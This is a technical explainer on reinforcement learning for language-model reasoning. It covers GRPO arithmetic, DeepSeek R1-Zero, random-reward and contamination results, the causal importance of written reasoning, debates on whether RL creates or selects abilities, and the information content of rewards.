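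If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so the total is zero.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
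|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all succeed or all fail, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model solves a question 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, and the same is true if it solves the question 99% of the time. At 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both. Developers therefore often filter out questions that are too easy or too hard for the current model.

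The older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), usually trains a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. The reward is hard to predict when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO replaces the second network with the group's average reward, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on maths problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so the algorithm probably mattered less than the reward and the base model.

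### What happened to R1-Zero

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The only instruction in the prompt was to give reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers.

Accuracy with one attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest level of another set of competition problems rose from about 55% to 90%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, reports the same AIME scores. The RL run cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding the base model's pretraining.

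The answers also grew steadily longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as at the start. In one attempt at an equation, the model stopped to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then went back over its steps.

Nobody rewarded length or checking directly. Suppose that, in the group of eight above, both correct attempts and one of the six wrong attempts include a check. The three attempts with a check have a total advantage of $2 \times 1.73 - 0.58 = +2.89$, and the five without one have a total of −2.89. Checking becomes more likely because it occurs more often in correct attempts. Longer reasoning can also help because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate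 results.

Some of the growth came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at update 8,200, when both answer length and accuracy jumped. Use of "wait" also rose sharply around then, after about update 8,000. Longer answers contain more of most words, so the count of reflective words overstates how much the style of reasoning changed.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The scores after each stage of R1's training show what the example answers and the rewards contributed:

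| Version | AIME 2024 | Follows formatting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| After SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| After RL with reward models added (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Training on the small set of examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. RL then recovered most of the difference. R1 ended up level with o1, which scored 79.2% on the same competition.

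### What the base model already did

RL can reinforce checking only if some of the model's attempts contain it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$. Both models started with similarly low scores and had the same RL training, with PPO. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

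Qwen had an advantage before RL began. It already checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target far more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of these behaviours than the smaller Llama, but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained them, then repeated the RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did equally well when all the example solutions reached a wrong answer. When the examples had the same length but contained only placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%. So the benefit came from the behaviours, not from correct answers or extra length. In the model fine-tuned on all four behaviours, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened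 the other two.

Training on text adapted from ordinary web pages can have the same effect. The team selected mathematics pages that showed these behaviours, had another model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After RL, Llama performed about as well as Qwen, while a control version trained on pages without the behaviours improved little.

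This makes R1-Zero's "aha moment" less mysterious. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. RL made checking much more frequent, but it probably did not have to invent it. Gandhi and colleagues' evidence comes from two small models, mainly on one game, and from runs of 250 updates. It shows that the right starting behaviours help a great deal, but a much longer run might still have discovered them in Llama. (Comparisons of pass@k before and after RL address the wider question of whether reward creates abilities.)

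### Random rewards

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard tests even when the reward was random, went to wrong answers, or depended only on format. This result raised doubts about what some RL experiments had measured. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

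On the plain policy gradient, random rewards should do nothing on average. If the advantage $A$ has no connection with the attempt $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A]\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one, which makes the second average zero.

One explanation is that clipping breaks this balance. Suppose clipping applies to each token, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further upward push beyond 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. Random pushes could then slightly favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in program code, and under this explanation, training on random rewards strengthened that habit,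 which happened to help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a new test that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that a contaminated model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions during training on spurious rewards, as one would expect if it were recalling stored answers.

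Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The reward contained no information about correctness in either case, so the prompt and the starting model must have supplied whatever the training reinforced.

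A higher score after RL does not alone show that the model learned from the reward. A convincing experiment needs a comparison with random rewards, more than one family of models, and test questions newer than the pretraining data. R1-Zero's AIME result fails the last requirement, because the base model's data ran to July 2024 and the competition had already taken place. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but admits that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Better evidence comes from China's 2024 national olympiad for high schools, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model, scored 43.2%. Memorized answers cannot easily explain that gap, because the olympiad took place after the data cutoff.

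### What the reward leaves untrained

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the group with two correct attempts, a pointless paragraph in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. If the model could have given the right answer without its written reasoning, the content of that reasoning has no effect on the reward. The average training update to the reasoning is then zero, as with random rewards, apart from side effects of training on the answer. Outcome rewards therefore provide no direct incentive for reasoning to be readable, complete or even relevant.

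Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of written reasoning. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it would have given after the full text. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

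$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% from then on. Each position in the first half contributes 0.53 (with logarithms to base 2), so the CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% from the beginning, the CIR is zero, which means that the model had settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

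Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases where the two answers agree. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks such as rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, the model answered more accurately while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

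To check that the reasoning was unnecessary, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were on average 5 points less accurate than those that did not, while on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that CIR and SR measure something real. The result also limits the conclusion, because the model mostly did not rely on its reasoning on tasks it could do without reasoning. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and a larger model may well depend more on its reasoning in problems that require long calculations.

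Here too, tasks that began with a high CIR or SR tended to end with one, and a few good examples before RL made a large difference. The team took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning by o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, with the final answers removed. The figures are approximate values at the end of the RL that followed.

| Example solutions before RL | CIR | SR |
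|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets, so the examples probably also taught the model better methods.

DeepSeek chose training examples for R1 that reason in the first person because users find them more engaging, but it warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance.

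Yu and colleagues similarly tried adding CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally improved both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also used a stricter version that removed restatements of the question, and the gains remained. On tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because it contains no information about how to solve them.

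## Whether reward creates abilities or selects them, 2025 to 2026

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned new methods, or it may have become more likely to use methods it already had. The difference affects what developers can expect from more training. Go programs trained through self-play kept improving after they passed the best human players, but training that only selects among a model's existing methods cannot take it beyond the best it could already produce.

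### More attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

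Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, its chance rises to 90% on eight of them and falls to zero on the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 80% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve two of the problems. With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, the base model's pass@256 is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or 99.4%.

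Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in one of their own runs, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

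The first 150 updates more than doubled pass@1 on new problems and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results to GRPO after a comparable amount of training.

The trained model also solved few problems that the base model couldn't. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 when it had many attempts, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved.

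Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes RL possible but also limits it. Attempts that differ from the model's usual outputs are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training mostly reinforces outputs that are already common. The reduced variety of the trained model's outputs explains part of the loss at large $k$. When they made its sampling more random to match the base model's variety, it did slightly better but still fell short of the base model.

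By contrast, a distilled model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. A network of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems if it is trained on solutions it would not have found itself.

### Lucky guesses and unlikely tokens

A model can also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. If the problem narrows the answer to 20 plausible numbers, at least one correct guess is practically certain. At large $k$, pass@k may therefore count problems as solved that a base model cannot really solve.

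Luck alone doesn't account for the base models' strength. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

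There is a weaker part to the argument. Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text of $T$ tokens is to a model, on average per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$, given the problem and the earlier tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, but this test covered only two problems. Because perplexity is an average, it can also be low for a solution that depends on a step the base model would almost never generate. For example, if a base model gives every token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.111. If one crucial token has a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.119, but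 the whole solution becomes 900 times less likely.

However many times a base model fails at a problem, its probability of solving it may still be above zero. Most researchers therefore ask whether the base model would find a solution in a feasible number of attempts.

### Longer training and combined skills

Yue and colleagues did not rule out that more training would change the result. *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning; Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), long training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. This is direct evidence against a fixed limit, but nobody can fully inspect the data the model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell which abilities it gained from reinforcement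 learning and which it already had.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) controlled which skills the models started with. Yuan's team first trained models on separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, and withheld their combination, $f(g(x))$, as Qu (2026) describes in *Primitives and Paths*. For example, if $g$ doubles the last letter of a word and $f$ reverses the word, then $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ttac". The team then used RL to teach the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings.

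Abdulsalam and colleagues object that pretraining already exposes a large model to many kinds of combined operations. RL may therefore have amplified a general tendency to apply one operation after another, even if this particular combination was new. To rule that out, a researcher has to control the pretraining as well.

### New procedures in a controlled setting

Abdulsalam and colleagues did so by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of string rewriting. Suppose the rules allow "dff" to become "b", "ae" to become "c", and "bc" to become "a". The string "dffae" then shrinks to "a" in three steps:

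$$\text{dffae} \to \text{bae} \to \text{bc} \to \text{a}$$

Pretraining used random chains of single steps, some that expanded a string and some that shortened it. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a string to one letter. It received a reward of 1 if its steps were in the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some of the steps were invalid.

The team limited each answer to 256 tokens. A solution made of single steps fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but each higher level needs one more step than the last, so the model has to find shortcuts. A valid shortcut either merges successive steps, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", or makes two independent changes at once, such as rewriting "dffae" directly as "bc". Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could classify every rewrite as a single step, a valid shortcut or an error.

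Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the problems at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After RL, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. During RL, it first got better at single steps. Merged steps became common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single steps by about update 12,500. By the end of training, most of the merged steps it used were ones it had found earlier.

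The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's successful attempts and trains on them by next-token prediction. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. The formula for GRPO suggests why. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, suppose a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The advantages of the attempts that contain it add up to

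$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

Take a group of eight with two successes. A valid shortcut appears in one success and one of the six failures, and an invalid one appears in one success and five failures. The total is +1.15 for the valid shortcut and −1.15 for the invalid one. Rejection fine-tuning never uses the failures, so it treats the two shortcuts alike and copies both. (With unlimited attempts and very small updates, the two methods would point in the same direction. The difference builds up over many updates on small groups.)

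The pretraining data also mattered. RL found many shortcuts only when pretraining had contained runs of several shortening steps in a row. In a control model, pretraining included about as many shortening steps but spread them out more, and RL did much worse. RL created procedures that were absent from the training data, but it built them from sequences the model had practised.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Its examples before RL showed how to remove one gate at a time. After RL, it also used shortcuts such as

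$$X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so $Y \oplus Y$ is always false. On four levels of circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 with 16 attempts each. The model before RL rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. RL required two of the shortcuts, and the model applied those correctly in all 42 test circuits where they fitted. It applied a closely related one, which training had never required, in 7 of 9. It never used a structurally different one, $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$, in any of the 11 circuits where that would have worked.

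This is strong evidence that reward can build a usable procedure that the starting model almost never produces. But the length limit put these problems out of reach. Before RL, Qwen3-4B solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so with more room it could presumably have solved many of the others one gate at a time. RL taught it a much shorter method for solving them.

### Help with problems just out of reach

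GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to bring such problems within reach in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. Choose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve within 256, get a teacher model to write solutions, and fine-tune on these.
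3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes some the model can now solve.

Across five models, the new method raised average pass@256 on three maths tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases where a starting model had failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts, 226 became solvable after training with the new method. The published counts also imply that 38 problems went from solvable to unsolved. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR gave a higher pass@256 than the new method on all but one of the tests.

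The result is weaker evidence about reward than the paper's title suggests, because each round includes a teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had found that learning from a teacher can extend what a model can solve. Some starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, though Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 20% for the base version of the same model. If a formatting problem or a short length limit lowered the starting scores, part of the improvement may have come from fixing that.

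### Choosing and improving a strategy

Other studies examine what changes inside the answers. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic problems. The problems use the numbers 0 to 10 under scrambled names, and counting returns to 0 after 10. In one kind of problem, the model is given a starting number and must find the result. For example, starting with 2, adding 3 gives 5, and multiplying by 4 gives 20, which counts as 9. In the other kind, the model is given the result, 9, and must find the starting number.

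The forward strategy works through the steps in order. This suits the first kind of problem, but on the second kind the model has to carry an unknown $x$ and solve an equation at the end. The backward strategy suits the second kind because it undoes the steps one at a time. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a random mixture, all for problems of two to five steps, and then ran GRPO. The table gives one-attempt accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

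| Strategy in the examples | Before RL | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies improved most because RL taught it within about 40 updates to match the strategy to the problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and the model must already know both strategies for it to happen. A model that had seen only one never developed the other.

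The backward-only model shows the second mechanism, strategy improvement. Its accuracy on problems that suit its strategy rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, although it had no other strategy to switch to. The improvement took longer than selection and required long problems in training. RL on short problems made both single-strategy models slightly worse.

Selection, the first mechanism, can improve a model more than the word suggests. The examples paired strategies with problems at random, so they contained no information about which strategy suited which problem. The reward supplied that information and doubled the model's accuracy, without creating a new way to solve any one problem.

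Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition, using problems in which the answer to one part becomes an input to the next. After the model had seen examples with two parts, RL extended the skill to three, four and five parts. Without two-part examples, RL did not improve the model's performance, even though it could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

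### A small share of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues looked for the improvement at the level of single tokens. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model supplied the token and the base model continued from there.

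| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices where they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL (95% interval: 77% to 109%). Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of it. The rest depended mostly on later token choices, and the base model's top choices at those places helped much less.

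The useful choices were hard to reproduce with a rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at set kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of 38 solutions that succeeded where the base model had always failed, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and only about 2% involved openings or pauses such as "Wait".

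The "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle amount to about 250 tokens in an average answer, or 4% of 6,217. Each one changes the text that the base model continues from, which is how they can redirect a whole solution. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a successful solution once it has the right choices, but not that it could make those choices itself, because the trained model was running throughout.

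In the same experiment, with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, in line with Yue and colleagues' finding. Unexpectedly, the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, though the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, and its lead over the base model could still be due to chance. A trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate what it has learned, because it makes better choices but gives less varied answers.

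### Three regimes

By this point the evidence seems to support both sides. Qu argues that whether RL creates abilities has no single answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do on the task in question. *Primitives and Paths* proposes two measurements before training:

- **Full-solution support** is how often the model produces a complete, correct solution. The measure is pass@k at the largest affordable $k$, with a check of some solutions for lucky guesses.
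- **Primitive coverage** is how reliably the model can carry out each step on its own. A tester breaks a known solution into steps, gives the model the right starting point for each, and says which operation to perform.

Coverage is the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j \, q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the chance of doing step $j$ of problem $x$ correctly. A model that gets three steps right 99%, 95% and 20% of the time therefore has a coverage of 20%. The two measurements give three regimes:

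| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Appear in some attempts | Reliable | Higher pass@1, little change at large $k$ |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | Higher pass@1 and pass@k, if any attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one is missing | Little, until other training supplies the missing step |

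If a model solves a problem but fails on the steps, Qu takes this as a sign that the test is flawed. The model may have memorized the answer or used a different method. A further check gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how much more often it finishes. A large increase suggests that the model can do the steps but has trouble combining them.

### Testing the regimes on three small models

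Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then G gives 12134. Each problem combines two to four operations and includes both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on different examples, then trained every version with the same 150 GRPO updates. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after RL, averaged over three runs.

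| Examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

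All three models learned F and G almost perfectly, but none could combine them before RL, even with 64 attempts at each new problem. Two of the three then learned nothing from RL. Gemma did learn, and Qu found the probable reason in its training records. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so GRPO had a few successes to reinforce.

A hundred combined examples made a large difference to models that had already learned F and G, but none to models that had learned only F. RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1 where complete solutions were still uncommon. For Qwen3-1.7B with F, G and 100 combined examples, pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so RL did more than favour answers the model could already find in 64 attempts.

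The test supports the measure of complete solutions much better than the measure of separate steps. Models trained on F and 300 combinations scored almost zero on G by itself. Qu's scheme would therefore class them as acquisition-limited, yet RL improved them. They had evidently learned to use G within a longer solution but not on its own. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the measure of separate steps predicts anything beyond what the measure of complete solutions predicts.

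It is also a very small test, with two artificial operations and steps that a program can check. A proof or a piece of software can usually be broken into steps in several ways, and each way may give a different coverage. Qu offers no principled way to decide how high a score must be to count as reliable, or how rare success must be to count as absent.

### Disagreements that remain

The regimes reconcile several results that looked contradictory. Yue and colleagues mostly studied problems that the base models could already solve in some attempts, and they found better pass@1 with little gain at large $k$, as amplification predicts. Yuan and colleagues taught the separate skills first and then tested their combination, which is the composition-limited case. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did much the same and saw no improvement, but two of Qu's three models didn't improve either. A few rare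 successes at the start may explain the whole difference, though confirming this would require measuring both starting models. Cai and colleagues used a teacher to supply what the reward alone couldn't produce.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' result fits less well. At difficulties 4 and 5, the pretrained model had no successes in 1,024 attempts, and the RL stage didn't include problems that hard. The model learned its shortcuts on easier problems, where it sometimes earned a reward, and then used them on harder ones. A forecast based only on the hard problems would have been wrong. Gemma's six solved problems lead to the same conclusion, that a developer has to measure success on the training problems as well as on the ones that matter in the end.

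The regimes also don't explain why trained models fail at problems that their base models could solve. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who found that RL applied directly to unfinished base models can improve results at large $k$, while fine-tuning followed by RL tends to concentrate the model's answers. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their maths experiments, and the trained models still had lower pass@k than the base models at large $k$. The difference could come from the models, the problems or the length of training.

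The length of training may matter most, because once a rare combination of steps becomes reliable, the model can use it as a single step in a longer combination, as the string-rewriting model did with its shortcuts. That model needed thousands of updates before its shortcuts became common, far more than the 450 in Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run or the 150 in Qu's.

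## How much training teaches and what it erases, 2025 to 2026

Longer reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model more attempts to learn from, but a pass-or-fail grade provides very little information about each attempt. An example solution contains far more information, though much of it may be irrelevant to why the solution works. This difference affects how much of a network RL needs to change and how much a model could learn from one user after release.

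### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures what we learn from an event by how unlikely it was. An event with probability $q$ gives $-\log_2 q$ bits. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward therefore gives, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The slope of this function is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive below $p = 0.5$ and negative above it. The maximum is therefore at $p = 0.5$, where $H = 1$, so a reward gives at most one bit per attempt on average. At $p = 0.01$, a success gives 6.64 bits but happens only once in 100 attempts, while each failure gives 0.0145 bits:

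$$H(0.01) = 0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.08$$

A label provides much more information on hard questions. In the earlier example with four answers, where the model gave the correct answer, D, a probability of 1%, a label identifies D every time and provides all 6.64 bits.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a better policy gradient method would not avoid this limit. The update is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability multiplied by the attempt's advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and the attempt, so all the update's information about the grader comes from the advantage, a single number. Other kinds of RL can learn more from an attempt. For example, a model-based agent also learns from what it observes during the attempt.

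Thinking Machines puts the loss on typical training text at around 1 bit per token, so a demonstration with a 2,000-token solution contains about 2,000 bits. Many of those bits encode word choices or variable names, and cross-entropy trains the model on them just as it does on the step that solves the problem.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that RL works so well because the few bits in a reward are all about success, whereas the useful bits in SFT are hard to pick out from the rest. This slightly overstates RL's advantage, because the reward also credits the irrelevant parts of a successful attempt, and that credit cancels out only over many attempts.

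### Thirteen trained parameters

If a reward contains so little information, a very small change to the network should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it possible to test this. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the network and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion.

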